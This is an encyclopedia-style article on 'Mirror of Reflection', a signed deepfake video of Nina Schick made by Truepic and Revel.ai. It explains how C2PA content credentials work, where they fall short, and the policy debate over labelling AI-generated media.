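# "Mirror of Reflection", the signed deepfake video of Nina Schick by Truepic and Revel.ai

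## How the video was made and released

"Mirror of Reflection" is a video in which an AI-generated likeness of the author Nina Schick talks about how hard it has become to tell real footage from fake. Truepic, a San Diego company that sells tools for authenticating photos and videos, made it with Schick and Revel.ai, an AI film studio in Amsterdam. They released it on 4 April 2023. The file contains a cryptographically signed statement that the video came from AI. In Truepic's press release, *First Digitally Transparent “Deepfake” Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023), the partners called it the world's first digitally transparent deepfake.

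The video's makers wanted to demonstrate that anyone who generates video with AI can label it at the moment of creation, using tools already on the market, and they hoped other companies would follow. In *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*, Hendrix's (2023) interview about the release, Truepic's chief executive, Jeff McGregor, spoke of trying to "plant a flag" for the technology.

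### Some terms

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Schick agreed to the whole project, but the video is still a deepfake because it is not a recording of her.

Provenance is the record of who made a media file, when and with what tools, and how anyone edited it afterwards. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, publishes an open technical standard for recording provenance, which is also called C2PA. Truepic helped found the coalition. Hendrix lists the other members as Adobe, Intel, Microsoft and the British chip designer Arm, and traces the coalition to two earlier efforts, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC.

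Content Credentials are signed provenance information attached to a file under the C2PA standard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes them as cryptographically signed metadata about where a piece of media came from. The name also covers the icon and panel that show this information to viewers. The signed package that holds the information inside the file is called the manifest. In non-technical usage, people call this package a Content Credential too, according to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026).

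"Mirror of Reflection" used signed information attached to the file, whereas a watermark is a signal placed in the picture or sound itself. NIST, the US standards agency, treats provenance tracking and watermarking as separate techniques. Coverage of the video blurred this difference from the start. Schwartz, in *Deepfake Video Showcases Authenticating Watermark and Warns Against Synthetic Media’s Disinformation Power*, called Truepic's signature a "virtual watermark". The same article also described an actual watermark. The voice-cloning company Resemble AI was experimenting with hiding very soft tones in speech that a computer can decode but a listener will not notice.

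### The makers

Truepic was about six years old when the video came out. Much of its business was selling media organisations and others a way to prove that a camera had captured a picture and to record any later edits. McGregor told Axios, in *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself*, that the company was working with more than 170 organisations, and that the work included a pilot with Microsoft to authenticate images from Ukraine. Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic's vice president of public affairs, told Hendrix that the Ukraine project used essentially the same technology as the deepfake. The signature marked the Ukraine photographs as genuine and the deepfake as synthetic.

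Truepic had a commercial interest in signing becoming widespread. It issues the certificate that each signed photo or video requires, at a price McGregor put at fractions of a penny. At that price the business depends on volume, and McGregor said that every piece of content on the internet should carry a signature.

Revel.ai supplied the likeness. Its co-founder and creative director, Bob de Jong, is a Dutch filmmaker who makes synthetic people for film. According to Amsterdam Dance Event's *Bob de Jong*, his best-known work is a set of deepfakes of the actor Morgan Freeman. One of them reached a large audience shortly before the Schick project. The Dutch YouTube channel Diep Nep posted it in 2021, crediting the concept to de Jong and the voice to a human performer, Boet Schouwink. It resurfaced on Twitter in December 2022 and drew more than 6.5 million views, as John reported in *This scarily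 realistic deepfake is terrifying Twitter*. Many people who shared it were alarmed, and some asked how anyone could keep such technology out of the 2024 US election.

Schick had worked in geopolitics, including on election interference, before turning to AI-generated media at the end of 2017. Her book *Deepfakes* came out in 2020. SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*, a biography on the US actors' union's site, lists Truepic among the companies she advises, and she called it "a company that I advise" on a podcast by the telecoms firm MetTel. Neither source gives a start date for that role, so it may have begun before or after the video was made. The press release described her as an author and generative AI expert and did not mention any advisory role at Truepic.

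### From the studio to the player

Truepic has published two accounts of the production. Its project page, *What happens if real is actually fake?*, describes the work in four steps. *From ‘Mirror of Reflection’ to AI slop* (2025), a look back written two years later, adds some of the practical detail.

De Jong began by renting a studio in Amsterdam, and Schick travelled there for hours of photography and voice recording. The crew recorded her from all angles with several cameras. The range of angles matters because a model learns a face from examples. If it is trained on few images of a head turned to the left, it has little information for generating that view in the finished video.

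The recordings also have to be consistent. In *Stranding astronauts on the moon*, Panetta and Burgund describe making an earlier deepfake, "In Event of Moon Disaster" (2019), in which a synthetic Richard Nixon announces the deaths of the Apollo 11 astronauts. They recorded the training data for Nixon's voice with one good microphone and the speech itself with another, and the mismatch alone badly degraded the output.

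Revel.ai then spent weeks training and refining its model of Schick. Truepic states on the project page that training continued until the output was indistinguishable from the real person. In the later account, the output was "nearly indistinguishable". Both are judgements by people who worked on the video, and neither account mentions testing whether viewers could tell the two apart.

Revel.ai then used the model to generate the video. This is the least documented part of the process. In its accounts, Truepic does not identify the software, state how much training footage was used, or explain what drove the synthetic face's movements, which could have been a performance by Schick or somebody else, or no performance at all.

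The partners signed and timestamped the finished video. Truepic's software wrote provenance information into the MP4 file, identifying the video as AI-generated and Revel.ai as its creator. The signature lets software detect later changes to the file but does not prevent them.

The last step was to publish the video in a player that could show the credentials. McGregor told Hendrix that viewers would see an icon in the top right corner, and that hovering over it would open a panel stating that the video contains AI-generated content, that Revel.ai created it, and when. The icon and panel appear only in players that support C2PA. McGregor acknowledged that video players across the web had yet to adopt the standard, so Truepic offered the video with an embed code that lets other sites show it with the panel intact. The press release promised a marking that worked across "any compliant platform",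 which excluded players that had not adopted C2PA.

While in Washington for the international Summit for Democracy, Ibrahim previewed the video in meetings with federal officials and people in Congress, especially those already thinking about generative AI.

The video was released in April 2023. Truepic wrote in 2025 that it took "several months of work", without saying when those months started, so late 2022 is a reasonable guess for the beginning of production. By 2025, Truepic could make a similar video in ten minutes with free tools.

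### The script and the voice

The synthetic Schick opens with the line "Some say that truth is a reflection of our reality", then asks what happens when people can no longer rely on their senses to judge what is authentic. The central image of the speech is "A world where shadows are mistaken for the real thing". The synthetic Schick also says that seeing things as they are sometimes takes a radical change of perspective. Schwartz quotes much of the speech.

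A year later, in Truepic (2024), De Jong said this image came from the allegory of the cave in Plato's *Republic*. Plato imagines prisoners who have spent their lives chained in a cave, facing a wall. A fire burns behind them, and people carry objects past it. The prisoners see only the shadows of these objects on the wall, and they take the shadows for real things because they have never seen anything else. A prisoner who gets free and turns around learns what has been making the shadows. The script follows the story closely, replacing the shadows with synthetic video and the turning around with a "change of perspective".

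The avatar remarks that the lines between the real and the fictional are blurring, and right afterwards, according to Schwartz, it morphs into a different person. This gives viewers who took the speaker for Schick a reason to doubt it, even if they see no icon or panel. The morph is visible in every player, unlike the signed data that also marks the video as synthetic.

It is unclear whether the voice is also synthetic. Truepic reports that Schick made voice recordings in Amsterdam and that the team trained the model "with that data in hand", which suggests a cloned voice, but the recordings could equally have been the narration itself. The press release attributes the likeness to "a multi-camera capture" and does not mention sound, and de Jong's earlier Freeman video had paired a synthetic face with a human voice. The credentials, as McGregor described them, do not help much either, because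 the panel contains only one statement about the whole file. C2PA's current guidance addresses this problem by allowing a signer to mark which portions of a video or audio file AI has modified.

### The claim to be first

The makers have worded their claim in several ways. In the press release, they call the video the first "digitally transparent" deepfake, while Schick, quoted in the same document, calls it the first signed AI-generated video. The project page uses the phrase "authenticated deepfake video". By 2024 Truepic was calling it the world's first transparent synthetic video, which is the broadest version of the claim and the hardest to defend. On the day of release, Axios attributed the claim to the makers, writing of "what they are calling the first transparent deepfake".

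There were earlier examples of transparent deepfakes, if "transparent" just means open about being fake. Creative Bloq's list of deepfake examples gives the Freeman video's title as "This is not Morgan Freeman". "In Event of Moon Disaster", a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project, went much further. For its premiere at a documentary festival in Amsterdam in November 2019, Panetta and Burgund covered the surrounding walls with mock advertisements for deepfake technology and produced a newspaper explaining how they had made the film. They put similar explanations on the project's website.

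Signing might address a weakness in these disclosures. A title or a newspaper is separate from the video file, so anyone who copies the video can leave it out. Panetta and Burgund asked visitors to their website what they thought was real after seeing the film. Despite the careful framing, only a little over half correctly identified Nixon's face as synthetic.

The idea of signing an AI image as AI-generated did not originate with this project either. Adobe had just unveiled Firefly, which generates images from text descriptions, and Axios reported that Adobe was already using similar tools to identify Firefly's output. Truepic wrote in its newsletter that month, *The World's First Digitally Transparent Deepfake Video*, that Adobe "will attach" Content Credentials to Firefly images, which suggests the practice had not quite begun. The same newsletter carried the announcement of the "first".

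"Mirror of Reflection" was new in a fairly narrow sense. It appears to be the first publicly released deepfake video to carry a signed C2PA statement of its AI origin. Its maker attached the statement when creating the video, and viewers could open it in the player. The video may well also be the first "signed AI-generated video", Schick's broader phrase, since the known Firefly precedent concerned still images.

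Nobody seems to have documented an earlier signed deepfake video. The closest comparable case came later, when Truepic added signed provenance to more than 30 deepfakes for researchers at the MIT Media Lab. The example shown in Truepic's *Enabling ethical AI research through provenance disclosure* is dated 15 May 2023, about six weeks after the Schick video. The claim that the Schick video was the first still rests mostly on its makers' word. McGregor told Hendrix that much of this technology had long been developed in laboratories and tested in universities. A signed deepfake could have existed in one of them without anyone announcing it.

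## What the signature proves and what it does not

Software that opens the signed file of "Mirror of Reflection" can check whose key signed the label and whether anyone has changed the file since, but not whether AI made the video.

### Building and checking a manifest

In the version of its standard dated April 2023, the month the video was released, C2PA calls each statement in a manifest an assertion. An assertion might give the model of a camera, list the edits to a picture or hold a thumbnail. Six months earlier, C2PA had added a field for the type of source behind a file, which a signer can use to declare that the content came from AI.

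Every standard manifest must also contain an assertion that ties it to one particular file with a hash, a short string of digits that software computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change to the data gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits whether the input is a text message or a feature film. Two files could share a hash in principle, but finding such a pair is far beyond any computer. The signing software hashes the video and writes the result into the manifest. C2PA calls this link between manifest and file a hard binding.

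An MP4 file is a series of blocks called boxes, and the manifest goes in its own box ahead of the picture and sound. The hash has to leave that box out, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. Viewers also start watching before the whole file has arrived, so the signer can divide a long video into pieces and hash each one. The software then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the whole video. To check one of n pieces against that hash, a player needs only log₂ n other hashes, or ten for a video in 1,024 pieces.

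Next the software assembles a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it. Signing uses a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the claim. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the claim hasn't changed since it was signed. The public key is safe to publish because nobody can work out the private key from it.

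A public key is only a number, so viewers need a certificate to learn whose it is. A certificate is a small file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to recognise secure websites. The checking software needs a list of which authorities to accept, and C2PA (2025) dates its official list to January 2024, nine months after the Schick video came out.

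Finally, a separate service signs a timestamp recording that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. After the signer's certificate expires, the timestamp still shows that the certificate was in force at the time of signing.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft, describes three steps for checking a file. The software first looks for a signed manifest. It then checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate is on a trusted list. Finally, it hashes the file again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

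### Truepic's file

McGregor's account to Hendrix fits this pattern. He said the system ran on "private key infrastructure", but the usual term is public key infrastructure, meaning the keys, certificates and authorities that let strangers check each other's signatures.

Truepic supplied the signing software and also vouched for the signer's identity, because it issues the certificates itself, a separate one for each file. The chain of trust therefore leads back to Truepic.

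The AI statement and the studio's name in the player's panel come from the manifest, where the signer chose to put them. The name on the certificate is separate, and McGregor did not give it. Truepic writes on its project page that the video was signed with Truepic's tools "and the creators, Revel.ai", which doesn't make clear whether the certificate named the studio, Truepic or a piece of software. Under the 2023 standard, the signer could be any of these, or someone using a pseudonym.

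### Four copies of the video

Imagine four files that look and sound the same to a viewer.

When a player that supports C2PA opens the untouched original, it finds the manifest, confirms the signature and the certificate, and hashes the video. The result matches the hash in the manifest, so the icon appears and the panel opens.

If someone changes a single byte of picture data in a copy of the video, the file's hash changes and it fails the check, even if the only visible difference is a slightly darker spot in the background. The signature is still valid because the claim it covers has not changed, but that claim no longer matches the video. If the person instead deleted the words "AI-generated" from the manifest, the manifest would no longer match the signed claim. In either case, the altered file would need a new signature to pass the check, and only the holder of the original private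 key can sign it under the original certificate.

The check fails whether someone darkens a spot or replaces the face, so a failure doesn't show how much the change matters. What the viewer sees after a failure depends on the video player. McGregor told Hendrix that any change breaks the signature and makes the icon disappear. A viewer would then see a video without an icon, and no warning that somebody had altered it.

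The next copy has been through an ordinary upload. Platforms routinely re-encode videos at other sizes and qualities, often losing or damaging the manifest. Ibrahim (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told senators that most social media platforms strip such data from what people post. The checking software finds no manifest in this copy, so the copy looks the same as a file that nobody signed.

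Almost every file lacks a manifest. In IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by the standards body for news metadata, 15 of 6,845 images had one as of July 2026, or about 0.22%. A missing manifest is therefore very weak evidence of anything. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts advise against trusting media less just because it has no provenance information, though they expect that people may start to do so once credentials become common.

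Losing the manifest is a bigger problem for a deepfake than for a genuine photograph. A news photo that loses its credentials is only unproven, but the Schick video then looks like ordinary footage of Schick, at least until the face morphs.

For the fourth file, someone with a valid certificate signs the same video with the false statement that it is a camera recording. The hash matches and the signature and certificate are valid, so the file passes every check that the original passed.

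*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image with the camera's own credentials. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Revocation is the system's only defence in such a case, and it works only after somebody notices the problem.

### Testing the "100% certainty" claim

A valid signature makes it practically certain that a particular key signed the statement and that the file is the one the signer had. Concluding that AI made the video also requires that the signer was honest and correct and that nobody else used the key, and the mathematics of the signature does not make any of these more likely. Truepic therefore overstates the proof when it writes on its project page that, with its display, "you and the world can now know with 100% certainty" that the video is AI-generated,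 as the falsely signed file shows.

In its explainer for the April 2023 version, C2PA wrote that its specifications make no judgement about whether provenance data is "true". In his Senate statement seven months after the release, Ibrahim also said that credentials are "not instant indicators of truth or falsehood". Further down the project page, Truepic describes signing as proof of who created each version of a file and confidence that nobody has edited it since. That description is much more accurate, but the signature proves who signed a version, and the signer may not have created it.

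There are good reasons to believe the label on this video. Schick took part, the makers published pictures of the production, and none of them had anything to gain by passing off real footage as fake. But these are reasons to trust the people involved, and they would be just as strong without the signature. The signature attaches their statement to the file and stops anyone else from changing it unnoticed.

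Some signers have a motive to label real footage as AI-generated. A false label would benefit a politician caught on camera, and is a form of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real footage as fake. Even a truthful label can help such a person. Young and colleagues point out that a genuine photograph with one trivial AI edit can be accurately labeled as AI-modified, and a viewer who sees only a short warning may dismiss the whole picture. They recommend showing where the image was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

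We can be more certain that a manifest is accurate if the generator signs its own output automatically. Young and colleagues argue that when Microsoft's servers both generate and sign a file in a secure setting, Microsoft can also affirm that the manifest's statements are accurate, because users cannot write something else. Viewers must still trust Microsoft. People decided what the manifest of "Mirror of Reflection" would contain, so its signature gives less assurance that the statements are accurate.

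The words "and the world" were also premature. In April 2023, viewers could see the label only in Truepic's own embedded player, and they had to trust it to run the check properly. McGregor told Hendrix that neither the big platforms nor the browser companies were involved with C2PA.

### Weaknesses in the standard

The worked example has so far assumed that the technical checks work, which Golaszewski and colleagues dispute. Their team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one member from the NSA, studied version 2.2 of the specifications, several checking programs and C2PA's scheme for certifying products. They used formal methods, which analyse a protocol mathematically to find every way it can go wrong. They object to how C2PA has put the underlying cryptography together, not to the cryptography itself.

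The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace it with another without the software detecting the change. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp of an image, and the verification programs displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original. This is a serious flaw for a journalist trying to establish when somebody made a video.

Revocation has problems too, because C2PA does not require checking software to find out whether an authority has withdrawn a certificate. Months after Nikon's revocation, Adobe's checker still reported the AI image as validly signed. Another certified checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes the check optional to protect privacy. The permitted method is to ask the authority about one certificate at a time, which reveals to the authority what somebody is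 looking at. Because Truepic uses one certificate per item, such a query could identify the exact video. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that software could download a list of all withdrawn certificates and consult it privately, but C2PA forbids that method.

C2PA has changed how it handles revocation since the Schick video. Under the April 2023 version, a manifest remained valid indefinitely even if the signer's credentials were later revoked. Under version 2.3, from January 2026, software checks whether the credentials were valid and unrevoked at the time of signing, which makes the timestamp more important.

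The one-byte test works only for bytes that the hash covers, and the signer can leave parts of a file out of the hash, for example so that a photographer can later remove a location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves out the GPS position. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in one of the phone's photos, and a certified checker accepted the file and displayed the false location.

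A file can also fail a signature check even if no one has altered it. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because a certificate had expired. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA's certification scheme, which ought to catch faulty products, relies largely on what companies report about themselves and includes no inspection of source code. They credit the Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA version 2.3 with adopting some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They call C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

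They did not test the 2023 file or Truepic's player, so their results do not show a flaw in either. Flaws also matter less in a demonstration video that nobody wants to forge than in a court exhibit. Still, "practically certain" describes what the cryptography can achieve when the surrounding software is sound, and in 2026 some certified software had flaws.

### Adding a watermark

C2PA's remedy for lost manifests is to keep a second copy in an online repository, where software can find it using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark carries an identifying number that software uses to look up the manifest. A fingerprint doesn't alter the video. Software computes it from how the content looks or sounds, so unlike the hash in the manifest, it stays roughly the same after compression. C2PA calls a credential with this kind of backup a Durable Content Credential.

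If the Schick video had a watermark that survived uploading, software could use it to retrieve the original manifest for an uploaded copy. The hash in the manifest would not match the copy, because re-encoding had changed the data. The copy probably came from the signed video, but someone might also have changed Schick's words.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 depended on a matching hash, either from the manifest in the file or from one recovered through a watermark. They advise developers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Applied strictly, that advice would leave most re-encoded copies of "Mirror of Reflection" without a public label. This seems too cautious for a statement as simple as "AI-generated", since re-encoding a video doesn't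 change whether AI made it. Young and colleagues accept that a robust watermark can reliably carry that kind of information.

Watermark detection is probabilistic, so software sometimes misses a watermark or finds one that is not there, and skilled attackers can remove or forge even good ones. A public key can be shared with everyone without helping forgers, but Ibrahim warned the senators that a public watermark decoder helps people who want to add or remove marks. If the decoder is kept private, other platforms cannot read the watermark. Fingerprints are even less precise. Two different videos can produce the same one, and C2PA recommends that a person review any match. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful for investigators but not a way to reach high confidence. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Watermarking* that every method of tracking AI content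 has important technical limits.

Watermarking the video and storing its manifest in a repository don't correct a false statement in the manifest. If someone signed the deepfake as a camera recording and then took both steps, the watermark would lead viewers to that false label.

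## The argument for labelling AI output and how it was received

The video's makers worried more about missing labels than about false ones. They believed AI companies already had the tools to label their output and that the remaining obstacles were commercial and political.

### The argument

None of the partners wrote the argument out in full, but their public statements fit together like this:

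1. People can no longer judge by eye what is real. McGregor told Hendrix that anyone could now use an image generator and that the results were good enough to deceive. His examples were recent fakes of the Pope in a puffer jacket, Elon Musk and Donald Trump's arrest.
2. Signing works now and costs fractions of a penny per item. This was also McGregor's claim. Schick made a similar point in Truepic's 2024 announcement of an award nomination, where she called it neither difficult nor expensive to show that something came from AI.
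3. Honest makers gain from signing. McGregor said that the label gave Revel.ai attribution, which he thought would begin to address disputes over who owns AI-generated work. De Jong, in Truepic's press release, wanted transparency so that society would keep accepting AI in entertainment.
4. The standard is open, so any company can follow it. McGregor called it the only one he knew of for digital content.
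5. Platforms do not yet display the labels. McGregor described them as slow or unwilling, and expected that some would act only under pressure from legislators. Ibrahim thought their incentives were "just not aligned right now".

In the press release, Schick summed up the argument's conclusion: "It's time to sign all digital content!"

The claim about human judgement has the most support, including from people with reservations about the other claims. Sam Gregory runs WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people make trustworthy footage of abuses. In *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, he called it unreasonable to expect people to spot realistic fakes (Gregory, 2023). Advice such as looking for a hand with six fingers works only until the generators improve.

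McGregor's claim about cost covered only the price of a certificate. A video platform would also have to change its upload system to keep the manifest, and then build a panel to show it. He identified both steps as missing but gave no figure for what they would cost.

The argument also depends on labels helping the people who see them, which the partners asserted but did not defend. McGregor told Hendrix that consumers could now "stop guessing" whether something is a deepfake, but a demonstration video could not establish whether they do, which would require empirical testing.

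Truepic sells signing technology, so most of these premises are also reasons to buy its product. A law requiring platforms to show credentials would enlarge its market. McGregor told Axios that fear of regulation was one reason other companies were becoming interested in labels. Truepic's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and outsiders can check much of it because the standard is public.

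### Objections and replies

On the day of the release, Axios pointed out that viewers mostly want to know that real footage is real, and that labelling a few fakes doesn't help them much when most genuine video has no label. McGregor replied that labels on synthetic video can educate the public and encourage other responsible companies, but he accepted that most content would need labels to minimise the harm from deepfakes.

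He advised people not to trust digital video in the meantime. He and Hendrix both worried that the spread of fakes would discredit real content too. His advice conflicts with that worry, because general distrust of video increases the liar's dividend.

C2PA also does nothing about people who want to deceive, because it relies on creators opting in and bad actors have no reason to do so. MIT Technology Review's *Cryptography may offer a solution to the massive AI-labeling problem*, published in July 2023, raised this objection after using the Schick video to explain C2PA. Siwei Lyu, a professor at the University at Buffalo, said that the lack of binding power left loopholes, although he considered the effort important.

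Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, replied in the same article that C2PA was "not a panacea". He compared it to a nutrition label, which shoppers can ignore before buying a sugary cereal. The comparison supports Lyu's argument more than Parsons's, because US law requires food companies to print nutrition labels rather than letting them opt in.

The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024) is the transcript of the 8 November 2023 hearing at which Gregory testified. David Doermann, a computer scientist at Buffalo and former research manager at the US military agency DARPA, told the subcommittee that adversaries would not follow a legal requirement to disclose AI use. He argued that someone willing to make pornographic fakes of another person would not hesitate to leave off a label. Representative William Timmons answered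 that Congress could at least set penalties for people within its jurisdiction.

Ibrahim, who also testified, replied that if more open-source AI models adopted safeguards, bad actors would have to turn to tools that are harder to use. That could deter casual misuse, but it would do less against anyone with modest technical skill because, as Gregory pointed out, users of some open-source image generators can remove the invisible watermark by deleting the line of code that adds it.

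Ibrahim told Hendrix that he worried most about local fakes, which the demonstration did not address, and mentioned a case at a high school in Carmel, New York. People can establish within seconds that Trump is not in handcuffs, but it is much harder to debunk a fake recording of a local principal making racist remarks. Whoever makes such a recording will not label it voluntarily, so signing would help only if the tool added the label automatically and the label survived, or if schools and news outlets could authenticate what the principal had really said.

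Even a correct label does not show whether the content is true, as MIT Technology Review also noted, because a politician can lie in authentic footage and a synthetic Schick can make accurate statements about deepfakes. Gregory was concerned about viewers who miss this distinction. In his example, a state-run television channel gains unearned credibility by signing its footage, while a citizen journalist who cannot safely use such tools loses credibility. He also argued that an AI label should not imply deception, since people make most synthetic media without malice.

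Truepic accepted this point. In his statement to the Senate, Ibrahim described credentials as a prompt for viewers to think about where something came from. He suggested that teaching the public what credentials mean might be harder than getting companies to adopt them. This answers the objection but weakens the original pitch, because viewers who have to weigh a file's history before an important decision are still partly guessing.

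#### Privacy and sexual deepfakes

Gregory supported provenance, and WITNESS, a member of C2PA, helped lead the coalition's work on threats and harms. But he disagreed about what the labels should contain and who should have to use them. He argued that viewers need to know how a piece of media was made, but not who made it. Survivors of domestic violence may need anonymity, and a government could use identity data to find its critics. He thought the law might require AI labels in some cases, but that provenance for other content should always be voluntary.

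The hearing gave him some grounds for concern. Timmons suggested that if real photos and videos came with metadata, its absence could show that a video was malicious. He then asked whether AI could find and delete videos without it, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. Doermann said it could, but warned that people can forge such data. If videos without metadata were deleted, a protester who removed identifying details from genuine footage could lose the footage.

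Truepic's position on real footage was close to Gregory's. Ibrahim told the senators that credentials on real photos and videos should be optional and off by default. This protects the protester but does not answer Axios's objection, because plenty of genuine video will have no label and viewers will learn little from a missing one. If nearly everyone signs, however, people with good reasons not to will come under suspicion. Schick's call to sign all digital content does not address this trade-off.

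A narrower and more defensible conclusion would be that AI companies should label their output automatically, while people who record real events should decide for themselves whether to label theirs. A label can show that a generator made a video without naming the user, so the loss of privacy is much smaller. Viewers still couldn't assume that unlabelled footage is real, but they would have accurate information about a growing share of what they see.

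Gregory told the subcommittee that with sexual deepfakes, it often doesn't matter whether viewers know the images are synthetic, because the victim suffers either way. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited a study in which non-consensual pornography made up 96% of deepfake videos. If that figure is roughly right, the labelling that the makers argue for does little about the most common kind of deepfake.

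Ibrahim said that if image generators marked everything they produced, police could more easily trace abusive images and have them taken down. That may be worthwhile, but it is an argument for marks that investigators can read, whereas "Mirror of Reflection" demonstrated an icon for viewers.

#### The ACLU's case against authentication

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) went further than Gregory. *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm* (Gillmor and Stanley, 2024) appeared some 20 months after the Schick video and discussed authentication schemes in general. Gillmor and Stanley feared that once credentials became standard, people would trust only media that had passed through products from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. In their example, a child writes a good photo editor at home, but a newspaper rejects pictures edited with it because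 it cannot know whether the child keeps the signing key safe.

Their other example is a person who films police violence and may want to hear the official account before revealing that a video exists. If the only trusted editing tools run on a company's servers, the police might obtain the footage from the company first. And if someone films on an older phone because they can't afford a recent one, officials can dismiss the video as unverified.

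McGregor's point that the standard is open only partly addresses this. Anyone may write software that follows C2PA, but the child's editor could produce a correctly formed manifest and still have a certificate that no checking program accepts.

Gillmor and Stanley also doubted that the schemes would keep fakes out. A forger could play a synthetic video on a high-resolution monitor and film the screen with a camera that signs its recordings. The new video would be validly signed as a camera recording, though the scene it shows never took place.

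The ACLU treated labelling AI output as a separate proposal and gave it less space. There is reason to expect little from such labels, because people can strip the signatures, make fakes by hand in Photoshop or run their own AI models, and it is unclear how anyone could force every large AI company to take part. The ACLU's more serious warnings, about privacy and exclusion, mostly concern signing real footage, so they are a strong objection to Schick's slogan but a much weaker one to the label on her video.

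Gillmor and Stanley preferred to rely on public education and on the ways people already judge media, such as asking who posted it and whether that person has a motive to lie. They expected the public to adapt, because a fake presidential phone call is new to voters only once. This seems too optimistic, since people may adapt by doubting everything. Gregory reported that false claims of fakery were the most common problem in the suspected deepfakes WITNESS analysed. Education is also slow, and Ibrahim, who supported it too, told Hendrix that it would take a generation.

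### From Washington to the Webby Awards

Ibrahim's previews in Washington gave the video its first known audience outside the project. He told Hendrix that on the same trip he presented the Ukraine project to the State Department, the US aid agency USAID and White House staff. After the trip, he expected federal agencies to begin joint discussions on generative AI. He also knew of several Senate offices considering transparency laws covering national security and the use of well-known people's likenesses.

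Hendrix's interview does not include any official's reaction to the video. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, directed the Commerce Department to develop standards for tracking provenance. The previews may not have led to the order, since Ibrahim said the discussions were already taking shape when he visited.

The timing helped with the press, because journalists had several reasons to write about labels at the time and the video gave them an example. Truepic reported the release in its April newsletter alongside the fake Pope pictures and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development and for provenance and watermarking systems. McGregor told Axios that the conversation had changed within two weeks.

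The coverage varied in quality. Axios and Hendrix questioned the makers about real footage and about platforms. The trade site MarTech Series reprinted Truepic's press release almost word for word. *Deepfake Video Showcases Authenticating Watermark and Warns Against Synthetic Media's Disinformation Power* wrongly called the signature a watermark and repeated a claim that nobody could alter or remove it without leaving evidence. Altering the signature does leave evidence, but someone can remove it without leaving any.

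By July, the video had become a standard example of labelled AI output. MIT Technology Review described the icon and the panel in a short paragraph that mentioned Truepic and Revel.ai but not Schick.

Ibrahim cited the video in his opening statement to the House subcommittee on 8 November. He called it the world's first transparent deepfake and said that people who see the video see its credentials, but the credentials appear only in a player that supports them. The transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability shows that no member asked about the video during the hearing, which lasted about an hour. Members' questions were mostly about sexual images, child abuse material and gaps in the law.

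Ibrahim used the video again on 29 November, in a written statement for a Senate forum on AI. This time he included a still with the icon in the corner. He urged social media companies to stop stripping credentials, and asked the government to sign its own communications and pay for research into how best to display and explain the labels. A Truepic executive brought up the video both times, so the statements are better evidence of the company's lobbying than of legislators' interest.

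In April 2024, a year after the release, Truepic announced that the video had been nominated for a Webby, an award for work on the internet. The Webbys received nearly 13,000 entries that year across all categories. Truepic presented the nomination as recognition for transparency, but the category, Best Use of AI in video, rewards innovative use of AI to create video or film.

In each category, the organisers' academy gives one award and the public votes on another. The public award went to a different video, according to The Webby Awards' *Turn the Lights Back On* (2024). The winner's credits list five people from the generative AI studio Deep Voodoo. The academy's choice is less clear because The Webby Awards' *28th Annual Webby Award Winners Announced* (2024) lists only highlights, which include neither "Mirror of Reflection" nor the academy's winner in its category.

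The video got some attention from technology journalists and awards judges, and Truepic kept it in circulation. Neither the press coverage nor Truepic's announcements give a viewing figure, whereas the Morgan Freeman deepfake drew millions of views on Twitter. They also don't report how many viewers noticed the icon, opened the panel or became better able to judge what they had seen, and a nomination or a mention in Congress doesn't show this either.

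### Truepic's later projects

Truepic later applied signing in several other settings, beginning with an MIT Media Lab project in May 2023 in which researchers had shown people deepfakes in an experiment. Truepic reports that the researchers then used the signed information to tell participants which videos were synthetic. The signature also allowed each file to be traced to the institution if someone later shared it out of context. This is a modest but sensible use of a label, because the researchers controlled how it was displayed and had good reason to be honest.

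In October 2023, Truepic announced a project with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the watermarking firm Steg.AI. According to Truepic (2023), the project let users automatically add provenance information to AI-generated images. Later that month, Truepic announced work with Qualcomm on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a smartphone chip. Ibrahim told the Senate that the chip can sign photographs and AI-generated images inside its most secure area.

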